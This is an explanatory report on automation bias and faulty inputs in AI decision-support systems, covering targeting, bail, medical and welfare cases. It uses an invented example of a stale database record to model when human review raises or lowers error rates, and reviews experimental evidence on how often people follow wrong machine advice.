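# How automation bias changes error rates in AI decision systems fed with faulty sensor or intelligence data

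## What are automation bias and faulty inputs?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, instead of checking other evidence. The idea comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with equipment, and developed through work on aircraft cockpits. It now also applies to welfare offices, police forces, hospitals and armies, which all use software that turns stored data into recommendations about particular people and places. Some of that data is wrong, so the software can work as designed and still recommend the wrong thing. The person reviewing the recommendation, if there is one, then has the last chance to stop the mistake.

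The FAA, the US aviation regulator, defines automation in *Automation* (2003) as a device or system independently doing a job that a person used to do. Many organisations instead use decision-support systems, software that recommends a decision and leaves a person to accept or reject it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives several military examples, including the Maven Smart System, which helps US forces identify targets, and Delta, which Ukraine uses to combine battlefield sensor data.

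### A depot that became a clinic

In an invented example, an analyst eight years ago saw army lorries unloading crates in satellite pictures of a long, flat-roofed building on the edge of a town, and correctly recorded the building in a database as a military depot. Two years later the army left and the health authority opened a clinic there. Nobody told the people who keep the database, so the database still lists the building as a depot.

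When war comes, an army on the other side starts to use that database. Its decision pipeline runs from sensor or source, through stored record and model, to recommendation, human review and action. A drone takes an accurate photograph of the building, showing vehicles at the doors and people carrying boxes. The fault enters when software looks up the coordinates, finds the old entry and attaches the category "depot" to the new picture. A model then combines the category with the amount of traffic and the distance to the front line, and gives the building a high score, as it should for a busy depot. The recommendation appears on an officer's screen as an active depot with a small picture beside it. The officer has forty such items to review before the end of the shift. The boxes look like ammunition to someone who has just read "depot". The officer approves the recommendation, and the strike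 goes ahead.

An input fault is a reading, record or match that is wrong before the model processes it, such as the old database entry that listed the clinic as a depot. A model error is a wrong output from correct inputs. For example, the database could have correctly listed the building as a clinic, and the model could still have ranked it as a target because buildings with flat roofs and lorries were usually depots in its training examples. Better training might fix that error, but it would not fix the old entry, because even a perfect model would treat the building as a depot if the database listed it as one.

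A system error and a faulty input are harder to tell apart than the definitions suggest, because one system's output is often the next one's input. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recount the case of the UK Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches. The fault was a software error if one takes the pipeline to begin with the accounting system, but a faulty input if it begins with the people who later used the system's figures as evidence of theft.

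Some failures are hard to classify for another reason. In 2016 a Tesla driving on its Autopilot system failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, attributes the failure to lighting and obstacles of a kind that were scarce in the system's training data. That makes it mostly a model error, though an engineer could reasonably also blame the camera for producing an image with so little contrast.

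### Kinds of input fault

Input faults come in at least six kinds. The examples are simple ones, and real cases often combine two or more.

| Input fault | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reading | The sensor reports a value that was never true | Ice blocks an aircraft's speed probe, and the display shows a false airspeed |
| Stale record | The entry was once true and the world has since changed | The depot that is now a clinic |
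| Mistaken identity match | A record or image attaches to the wrong person or thing | A face search links a suspect's photograph to a stranger who looks like him |
| Missing data | A fact that matters is absent, and the system carries on without it | Lane markings have worn away, and a self-driving car has nothing to follow |
| Deliberate falsification | Somebody alters the input in order to mislead | A prankster changes a road sign, and the car's camera picks up the wrong limit |
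| Data used outside the conditions they were collected for | The data are accurate for one purpose and misleading for another | A benefits office treats a yearly tax figure as proof of what a claimant earned in one fortnight |

Some of these faults are harder for the user to notice than others. A false airspeed reading may jump around or contradict the other instruments. A stale record shows no such signs because it has the right format and an official source, and it may even seem more reliable for having stood for years. Missing data can be harder still to notice because the screen shows nothing to question. In the invented case, the clinic is also missing from the army's list of protected medical sites, so one real-world change has left a stale record in one database and a gap in another.

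An input-quality check is an automatic or human test of whether an input can be trusted, done before anyone uses it. A simple rule could flag the depot entry because of its age, but somebody would have to look to find out that the building had become a clinic.

### The two errors

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, developed the concept of automation bias in the 1990s. Airlines and regulators had introduced automated aids to reduce human error. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the research, Skitka argued that the aids might also create new kinds of error and named two.

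An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A commission error is following a system's wrong output. In one of Skitka's experiments, students carried out a simulated flying task with an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. She warned them that the aid was sometimes wrong and that their other instruments never were. Sometimes a gauge went into the red and the aid gave no alert, and a student who did nothing made an omission error. At other times the aid recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, and a student who followed the recommendation made a commission error. The students often made both kinds of error.

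Either kind of error can lead to a strike on the clinic. An officer who approves the strike because the screen shows a depot makes an error of commission. An officer who would normally stop at a warning about medical sites, and takes the lack of one to mean that there are none nearby, makes an error of omission.

Skitka's definition of a commission error is narrower than the one above. It covers people who follow the machine without checking other available information, or despite indications that contradict it. Her students always had instruments that they knew to be accurate, but an officer may have no independent evidence, meaning information about the case that did not pass through the faulty source. Such evidence could be a recent map, a call to somebody in the town, or a photograph that the officer examines before seeing the label. Three reports that all copied the category from one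 database count as a single piece of evidence. If the system has a good record and the officer has nothing else to go on, approving its recommendation may be reasonable. A wrong approval in that situation is still a commission error under the broader definition, and it can kill people, but it is not automation bias. A wrong approval is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer trusted the machine too much.

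Researchers have found ways to separate automation bias from the effects of faulty inputs. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with advice from an AI system. They counted the cases in which wrong advice overturned a correct initial judgment. These errors can't be explained by experts lacking the means to judge the images correctly, because they had already done so without the AI.

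The concept of automation bias arose from cockpit systems but is now applied more widely. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines it in much the same way, as over-reliance on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them, and reports that evidence of it in work with generative AI has accumulated.

### Complacency, aversion and orders

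Automation bias is easily confused with complacency, which is a failure to keep watch. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both, which other researchers had usually treated separately. They found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. An officer who never opens a photograph because they are busy answering radio calls is complacent, while one who opens it, notices an ambulance and approves anyway because the score is high shows automation bias by giving the machine's output too much weight. In practice the two overlap, especially in omission errors, where an observer sees only that nobody acted.

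Algorithm aversion is rejecting a system's advice when it is right or more reliable than one's own judgment. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own wrong judgment instead. They also argue that aversion is not simply the opposite of automation bias, because although a strong bias towards the machine rules out aversion, a person without that bias may just weigh the advice sensibly. Aversion can look wise when inputs are faulty, since an officer who distrusts every machine recommendation will spare the clinic, but that officer will also reject sound recommendations.

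Some people follow the system because a rule orders them to. If standing instructions require officers to approve every target above a certain score, you can't tell from an approval how far the officer trusts the software. The clinic is no safer, but the remedy is different, because training officers to think critically achieves little while the instruction stands. Kahn and colleagues similarly treat over-reliance as human error unless the operating procedures tell staff to carry out recommendations without critical thought.

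### How much say the person has

Discretion is a person's authority and practical ability to depart from the system's output. It comes in degrees. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, set out a scale of ten levels. At the bottom the person does everything by hand. Higher up, the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single recommendation, and higher again it leaves the person only a limited time to veto what it is about to do. For wrong decisions, four positions matter most:

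- **The person decides, with advice.** The officer chooses targets and may consult the system's ranking or ignore it.
- **The person must approve.** The system picks the target, and nothing happens until the officer agrees.
- **The person may veto within a time limit.** The system will go ahead unless the officer stops it, say within sixty seconds.
- **The person is absent.** The system selects and acts.

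The largest step is from approval to veto, because it reverses the effect of doing nothing. If an officer is distracted, unsure or still waiting for a call back from the town, the clinic is protected under an approval rule but not under a veto rule. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people consistently judged harmful inaction less severely than harmful action with the same outcome. If that holds for officers at a screen, the prospect of less blame may also make it easier for them to let the clock run out.

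An organisation's chart may show one of these positions while its staff work in another. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax data against the earnings welfare recipients had reported, staff were formally responsible for checking debt notices, but performance targets rewarded the number of notices they issued. Some scholars call it "quasi-automation" when a person signs decisions that the system has in effect already made.

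Following earlier academic work, EDPS gives four conditions for effective oversight. The system must let a person intervene, and that person must have the information needed to judge its output, real power to override it, and intentions that fit the role. In the depot case, the officer has a button to intervene, the authority to press it and the desire to avoid hitting a clinic, but lacks the information needed to judge the output because the screen shows only what the database holds.

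Human review does not guarantee better results, and the regulators who ask for it now acknowledge this. The French data protection authority, CNIL (2024), warns that human intervention can make an automated system's results worse, either because people accept its suggestions blindly or because they reject them on principle. EDPS (2026), in a checklist on human intervention, adds that the effect depends heavily on how an organisation designs and carries out the oversight.

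Two rates describe how a reviewer changes the number of errors. The correct override rate is the share of wrong outputs that people replace with the right decision, as when an officer recognises the clinic and calls off the strike. The wrong override rate is the share of right outputs that people replace with a wrong decision. More discretion gives people more room to make both kinds of override. Faulty inputs increase the number of wrong outputs and can also deprive the reviewer of the evidence needed to catch them. When inputs are wrong, does more or less discretion produce fewer wrong decisions?

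## When does human discretion lower the error rate?

Human discretion lowers the error rate when people correct more errors than they introduce. Whether they do depends heavily on how often the inputs are wrong, and a reviewer who looks useful can easily raise the error rate. A small model illustrates this, though it is deliberately simplified and not an established formula.

Let q be the share of cases with faulty inputs, c the correct override rate and w the wrong override rate. Assume that faulty inputs always produce wrong outputs and sound inputs always produce right ones. If nobody can override the system, the error rate is q. If people can override it, the error rate is q(1 − c) + (1 − q)w, where the first term is the wrong outputs they miss and the second is the right outputs they overturn.

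Error rate without discretion = q

Error rate with discretion = q(1 − c) + (1 − q)w

Discretion therefore helps only if qc is greater than (1 − q)w, and the break-even point is q = w/(c + w).

Suppose that reviewers correct 40% of wrong outputs and overturn 3% of right ones. If q is 2%, 20 of 1,000 cases have faulty inputs. The reviewers correct 8 of these, miss 12, and overturn about 29 of the 980 right outputs. That makes about 41 errors, so discretion raises the error rate from 2% to 4.1%. If q is 10%, the reviewers correct 40 of the 100 wrong outputs, miss 60, and overturn 27 of the 900 right ones, so the error rate falls from 10% to 8.7%. These reviewers lower the error rate only when q is above about 7%.

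The wrong override rate matters because it applies to nearly all cases. Even a reviewer who caught every wrong output but overturned 3% of the right ones would add more errors than they removed unless q was above about 2.9%. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, made the same point about psychological tests. A test is worth using only if it yields more correct decisions than a psychologist would make from the base rates alone.

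Contrary to the model's assumption, some faulty inputs in real systems cause no error, and some sound inputs lead to wrong outputs. The condition still applies if q is the share of wrong outputs, whatever their cause. The cause matters mainly through its effect on c, since people notice some kinds of fault more readily than others. An input-quality check that sends only doubtful cases to a person also changes the calculation, because it raises q among the cases that person sees.

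### When one error costs more than the other

The error counts so far treat bombing a clinic and sparing a real depot as equally bad. In the depot example, the system only recommends strikes, so missing a fault means striking on a wrong input, and a wrong override means sparing a real depot. Discretion is worth having if the first error is more than (1 − q)w/(qc) times as bad as the second. At q = 2%, that ratio is 29.4 to 8, or about 3.7. Most people would consider bombing a clinic far more than 3.7 times as bad as sparing a depot, and on that view the officer's discretion is worth having even though it doubles the number of errors.

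Rejecting a sound warning can also be the worse error. If the operator of an air defence battery rejects a sound warning of an incoming missile, more people may die than if an interceptor were wasted on a false alarm. EDPS defines effective oversight as human involvement with a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Whether a reviewer meets that standard can depend on how much weight an organisation gives each error, and it should settle those weights before it decides who may override what.

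### What a correct override requires

A person can correct a wrong output only if they check it, independent evidence reveals the fault, and they act on that evidence. The correct override rate is the product of the rates at which these three steps succeed. Suppose a reviewer checks 80 of 100 wrong outputs, the evidence reveals the fault in 50 of those 80, and the reviewer overrides 40 of those 50. The three rates are 80%, 62.5% and 80%, so the correct override rate is 40%.

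*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, similarly distinguishes between whether the relevant cues are accessible, observable and timely, whether overseers can notice them, and whether overseers have the opportunity, ability and resources to intervene. It lists poor attention, motivation and training among the reasons people miss available cues.

Automation bias lowers the first factor. If the reviewer checks only 40 of the 100 wrong outputs and everything else stays the same, c falls to 20% and the break-even point rises to 13%. At q = 10%, discretion used to help but now raises the error rate to 10.7%.

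The wrong override rate may well fall too, however, because a person who accepts outputs unread does not wrongly reject them either. If c and w both halve, the break-even point stays at 7% and the benefit at q = 10% merely halves. A reviewer who approves everything has a c and a w of zero, and the error rate is exactly what it would be with no reviewer at all. So automation bias mostly wastes the reviewer. It makes discretion worse than full automation only if people go on rejecting right outputs while they wave the wrong ones through. (Compared with a careful person working without the system, of course, it can do plenty of harm.)

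The second factor depends on independent evidence. An officer who has only what the database holds can study the screen for an hour and still see a depot. The correct override rate falls towards zero, but the officer may still reject sound recommendations out of general unease. With c at zero and w at 3%, discretion raises the error rate at every value of q below 100%, and at q = 10% the error rate reaches 12.7%. A second officer with the same screen would not help, but a phone call to the town might. The call's evidence does not have to be more reliable than the database, as long as it is unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

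People can catch bad scores when they have other information about the case. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes research on a child welfare hotline where staff used a risk score to help screen reports. They were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score misstated the risk, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. The screeners presumably had details of each report to compare with the score.

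Even a person who has found a fault may go along with the output. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright interprets this to mean that a recommendation changes the consequences of certain decisions for the judge. For example, a judge who releases somebody against the system's advice may expect more blame if it goes wrong. The results are consistent with that explanation but don't rule out others. If it is right, a reviewer may need quite strong doubts before overriding the system, and extra evidence alone will not raise c very far.

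### The case for the formula

The best argument for removing discretion dates from 1954, when the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared experts' judgments with simple statistical rules. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews the argument and the evidence since.

The earliest study Meehl found dates from the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried to predict which Illinois prisoners would violate parole. Burgess scored 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had held a job, as 0 or 1 and added them up. This simple tally matched or beat two prison psychiatrists. Its predictions of success were right 86% of the time, against 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. Its predictions of failure were right 51% of the time, against 30% and 51%.

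Later reviews found similar results across many fields. Recht cites one by Grove and colleagues (2000), which covered 136 predictions. Mechanical methods did clearly better in 46% of them and about equally well in 48%, while human judgment did clearly better in fewer than 6%. Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that linear models beat clinical intuition at predicting numerical outcomes even when nobody has worked out the best weights. Burgess's tally, which weights every factor equally, is one such model.

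Recht explains why we should expect this. A rule that sees only the file must make the same prediction for everyone with an identical file, and the best prediction depends only on how often the outcome occurs in that group. If 70 out of 100 parolees with the same file stay out of trouble, predicting success for all 100 will be right 70 times. An expert who knows that 30 will fail, but has only the file to identify them, can only pick 30 at random and will be right about 58 times out of 100. Recht argues that the comparison favours the rule from the start, because when predictions are judged by their average success, a rule built to maximise average success is bound to do well.

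Meehl's comparison gives the expert and the formula the same information, so the expert lacks the independent evidence on which c depends. If the file is wrong, both start from the same errors, and the expert has no advantage. Bad data alone is therefore not an argument for discretion, although people often treat it as one.

A formula can also tolerate some bad data. If one in ten buildings listed as depots has always turned out to be something else, a rule fitted to checked outcomes will give each listed building a 90% chance of being a depot. That is correct on average, but the rule can't identify which one is the clinic. A tally of many factors also limits the effect of any one error. One wrong entry in a prisoner's file moved Burgess's score by only one point out of 21. The pipeline in the depot example lacks this protection because one wrong category changes how the model and the officer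 interpret everything else.

The argument for the formula assumes that the future will resemble the past, so it is weakest where records go out of date. Recht warns that populations often change faster than anyone updates the rules. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason, but medical risk assessments may stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years. If an army has moved out of half its old depots since anyone last checked, the 90% figure is out of date too. Missing data is also a problem, and Recht notes that statisticians have no particularly good methods for dealing with it. In these conditions a person could do much better than the formula, but only if they have fresh information.

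### The broken leg

Meehl also described the best-known exception to his own rule. Suppose an actuarial table gives a 90% probability that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows that will ignore the table and predict that he stays at home. Defenders of human discretion answer the statistical case by arguing that people often know such facts and the formula leaves them out. A clinic in a building listed as a depot looks like a perfect example, since the clinic's presence outweighs everything in the record.

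The broken-leg example makes overriding look easier than it is. The broken leg is certain, its relevance is obvious, and the person making the prediction already knows about it. With a stale record, the decisive fact exists, but the person deciding usually doesn't know it, and nothing prompts anyone to look for it. The example therefore supports giving discretion to people who have their own source of information, such as a caseworker who has just spoken to the family, much more than to an officer working through a queue of forty items.

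People also see broken-leg exceptions where there are none. Meehl proposed checking how often a clinician had been right when they previously said a case was different, and ignoring them if the table had done better. In practice, that means measuring c and w instead of arguing about whether experts have special insight.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American bail decisions and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. A judge who overrides at random is as likely to override a correct output as a wrong one (c = w), so random overrides reduce errors only if the system is wrong more than 50% of the time.

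*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes a study of what judges who outperform an algorithm do differently from other judges. Researchers collected facts from the case reports, including where the defendant lived, any aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation. When they added these to a model of the judges' behaviour, it became better at predicting the decisions of judges who outperformed the algorithm and worse at predicting those of the rest. That suggests that the better judges picked out relevant facts from the extra information. The sample included only 62 judges, so the finding is tentative.

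Extra information does not ensure that people override an algorithm correctly. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a paper on college advising, cites research in which people had information that the algorithm lacked and still misjudged when to override it. It also cites the example of Kentucky, where judges using a risk assessment tool were more likely to override a low-risk score for a Black defendant than for a white one. An average wrong override rate can hide such differences, which can harm people even when total errors fall.

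The bail results probably understate what people could do about faulty inputs. An algorithm that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date can be wrong even if every record is correct, and nobody can check the prediction in advance. Faulty inputs should be easier to correct, provided that the reviewer has the means and the time, because they concern present facts, such as whether a building is now a clinic.

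### Ability and readiness to override

One reviewer may catch more faults than another by being better at telling good outputs from bad ones, or by rejecting more outputs of both kinds. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people and instruments pick out signals from noise, separates these two explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to oversight, treating inaccurate or unfair outputs as the signals to detect.

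The theory describes the reviewer with two numbers. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well they can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and it is zero if they can't. The criterion is how much evidence they require before they override. In the standard version, d′ = z(c) − z(w), where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A reviewer with a c of 40% and a w of 3% has a d′ of about 1.6. The table keeps d′ fixed and changes only the criterion.

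| Readiness to override | Correct override rate | Wrong override rate | Error rate if q = 2% | Error rate if q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 0.1% | 1.95% | 9.4% |
| Medium | 40% | 3% | 4.1% | 8.7% |
| High | 64% | 10% | 10.5% | 12.6% |

The reviewer with the highest correct override rate produces the most errors in both columns. When faults are rare, only the reviewer most reluctant to override reduces errors, and only slightly. Telling staff to be more sceptical moves them down the table, while better evidence improves d′, their ability to tell faulty data from sound data. If better evidence raised the correct override rate (c) to 80% and left the wrong override rate (w) at 3%, the error rate at q = 10% would fall to 4.7%.

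*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applies signal detection theory to autonomous weapons. It derives the best criterion from the frequency of real signals, the detector's sensitivity and the relative benefits and harms of the outcomes. The same logic applies to a reviewer deciding whether to override a system. If 2% of outputs are wrong (q = 2%), right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. If accepting a wrong output and overriding a right one are equally harmful, the reviewer should override only on evidence that is at least 49 times likelier to appear when the output is wrong than when it is right. At q = 10%, this threshold is 9. If accepting a wrong output is ten times as harmful as overriding a right one, the threshold at q = 2% drops from 49 to about 5.

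Some leaning towards the machine is therefore sensible. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that a person working with an automatic classifier does best with two criteria for accepting that something is a signal, a looser one when the system has raised an alert and a stricter one when it has not. But if q has risen without anyone telling the reviewer, a criterion that used to be right may now lead the reviewer to trust the system far too much.

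*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that evaluations based on accuracy and on agreement with the AI can miss a shift in people's criterion, meaning how much evidence they demand. For example, two groups of officers might make the same number of errors, one by striking too many clinics and the other by sparing too many depots.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used signal detection theory to examine more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. Their model assumes that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it, so advice can change an answer only when the AI disagrees. People override the AI correctly when they would have been right alone and resist its wrong advice, and wrongly when they would have been wrong alone and reject its good advice.

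People took the AI's advice only 34% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it disagreed and was wrong. Applying the condition above to these results gives a c of roughly 45%, a w of roughly 18% and a break-even point of about 28%. The AI was wrong in 23% of cases, so by this rough calculation, which pools very different tasks, letting people decide raised the error rate to about 26%. Berger and colleagues conclude that people could not distinguish good advice from bad well enough and also took too little of it. This differs from the usual picture of automation bias, though people who have already given an answer may defend it harder than those who see the machine's answer first.

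The same data show that independent evidence is hard to get. Berger and colleagues also tested a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case separately and, if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. This was more accurate overall than giving people the AI's advice. But in disagreements where the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time. People tended to make the same mistakes as the AI on the same cases, even without seeing its answers.

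## How often do people follow wrong advice from a machine?

In experiments, people follow wrong advice from a machine between about one time in twelve and two times in three. The range is wide partly because conditions differ, as between a pathologist studying a clear image and a student juggling three tasks. It also depends on how researchers calculate the rate. They divide the number of bad decisions by different totals, such as the cases where the machine was wrong, all the cases, or the errors people make with no machine. Only a rate among the cases where the machine was wrong gives a direct estimate of the correct override rate, c.

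### The simulated flight task

In the classic experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (*Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Their abstract reports that people without the computer did better. Skitka's final report for NASA describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail and gives a more mixed result.

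Eighty undergraduates each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half had the automated aid and half had only the instruments. Across 100 events, the aid failed to flag six that needed a response. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of those six, or 3%. Students with it missed 2.44, or 41%. The events were therefore easy to see, and having the aid made students much less likely to notice them. Both groups faced the same events on the same screens, so general inattention can't explain the gap.

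On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions, or about 65%. Only one student avoided all six errors, and nearly a quarter made every one. In a second experiment, 144 students did somewhat better, following an average of 3.25 wrong instructions and missing an average of 1.85 events.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall, handling an average of 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, against 83.7 for those without it. On the 88 events where the aid was right, it raised the average number handled correctly from 71.9 to 83.0. On the 12 where it failed, it lowered that number from 11.8 to 5.6. If students had behaved the same way however often the aid failed, it would have stopped improving their overall scores once it failed on about 20% of events.

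By a rough estimate from the same numbers, letting the students overrule the aid helped only slightly. The aid alone would have handled 88 events correctly, and the students added less than one. In the terms used above, c was about 47%, and the wrong override rate, w, was about 6% if it includes every failure to act on a right instruction. The break-even point was therefore about 11%, just below the aid's actual error rate of 12%.

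The students seem to have followed the aid to save themselves the trouble of checking the instruments. Those who said it let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds. Overconfidence in the aid does not explain why they followed it. They knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges never were, and they guessed that about 82% of its instructions were right when the true figure was 94%.

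### Wrong advice in medicine

Rosbach and colleagues report that clinicians are 26% more likely to make an incorrect judgment when a decision-support system gives wrong advice, a pooled estimate they credit to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera. Their wording describes a relative increase, so if clinicians would get 20 cases in 100 wrong by themselves, wrong advice would raise the number to about 25. The figure does not mean that clinicians follow 26% of wrong advice, and it doesn't include any benefit from correct advice.

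A different measure, used in medical reviews, is the rate of negative consultations, in which a clinician abandons a right answer after seeing wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite a review by Goddard and colleagues (2012) that put the rate at 6% to 11% across several medical specialties, and they measured a rate of about 7% in their own pathology experiment.

The 28 experts each estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, alone and again with the AI, which gave 560 aided estimates. Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. In 67 cases, an expert switched sides to agree with the AI, which turned a right answer into a wrong one 38 times and a wrong answer into a right one 29 times. The 7% is 38 out of 560. Those 560 include every case in which the AI was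 right, so the rate must be higher than 7% among cases where the expert was right alone and the AI was wrong.

By this count, following the AI did slightly more harm than good, but it made the experts' estimates more accurate on average. Their average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 when they had unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds. The AI moved many estimates a little closer to the truth but moved a few to the wrong side of the cutoff. Those few should matter more to a laboratory that only needs to know whether a sample qualifies for a test.

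Some of the 38 reversals may have nothing to do with the AI. People estimating tumour cells by eye often disagree with one another, and an expert may give a different estimate two weeks later. No group repeated the task without the AI, so the experiment can't separate the AI's influence from this ordinary variation.

Radiologists in another experiment did far worse when the advice was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes work by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into standard diagnostic categories. Each image came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was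 right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, and very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Those falls look so large partly because they compare accuracy after wrong suggestions with accuracy after right ones. Right suggestions presumably made the radiologists more accurate than they would have been alone, so inexperienced readers probably lost fewer than 60 points relative to working alone. A reader could also reject the suggestion and then choose a different wrong category, so not every error came from following the machine's advice. Even so, very experienced radiologists got more than half the cases wrong after wrong suggestions, despite having the images in front of them, so expertise is clearly not enough protection.

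*Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites research in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Patients received unnecessary drugs in about 10% of the cases.

Newer evidence concerns systems that answer in prose. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which wrong output from a large language model biased physicians' diagnostic reasoning. It seems plausible that fluent, confident prose is harder to resist than a number or a category, but *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

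### Cadets, civilians and aircraft

Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment much closer to the officer's decision about the depot. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or hostile. The study compared them with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries that Horowitz and Kahn had published in 2024.

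Participants judged each aircraft by the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice pictures, they had ten more with parts of the aircraft obscured and a limit of seven or ten seconds. They gave a first answer. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The screen described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

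The main analysis covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check all three features against a guide.

| Result | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, share of all those trials | 9.0% (143) | 3.9% (20) |
| Did not switch on right advice, share of all those trials | 45.1% (718) | 44.4% (229) |
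| Followed wrong advice, share of wrong-advice trials, adjusted | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The rates in the last row are about twice those in the second because they leave out the trials in which the advice was right, roughly half of the total. They are also adjusted for each person's age, sex, practice score, attitudes to AI and background in it, but this changes little, since dividing the raw counts by half the trials also gives about 18% and 8%. The last row is the one to compare with other experiments. Even its rates may be low, because they count only people who changed their answer and so miss anyone who had already misidentified the aircraft before receiving matching wrong advice.

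Kahn and colleagues label the 45% and 44% "algorithm aversion", but the figures almost certainly include many people who agreed with the AI from the start. If the advice was right in half of the 1,592 civilian trials, the 718 cases of aversion would mean that people rejected good advice about 90% of the time. More likely, many had already identified the aircraft correctly and kept their answer. The number of trials supports this, because 1,592 is close to the total that random assignment would produce for all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice matched the first answer. The 45% therefore doesn't measure how often people wrongly overrode the AI. Kahn and colleagues also caution that their measure can't fully distinguish distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

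The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is better supported, but the reason for it is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI help. The cadets were also much better at the task. In untimed practice, they correctly identified 77% of the aircraft, while the civilians identified 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take almost any advice. Adjusting for practice scores does not eliminate the gap, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill.

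The two groups also answered three years apart. The civilian data date from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Knowing about technology might affect how far people trust an AI, even though, as Kahn and colleagues argue, recognising a wing shape doesn't depend on it. The cadets were all volunteers from one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries.

Kahn and colleagues may mostly have measured a readiness to take advice, rather than a bias towards machines in particular. Averaged over all the rounds, the civilians changed their answers about as often on advice from a human analyst (11.1%) as from an AI (12.1%), and the cadets' figures were 6.1% and 6.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

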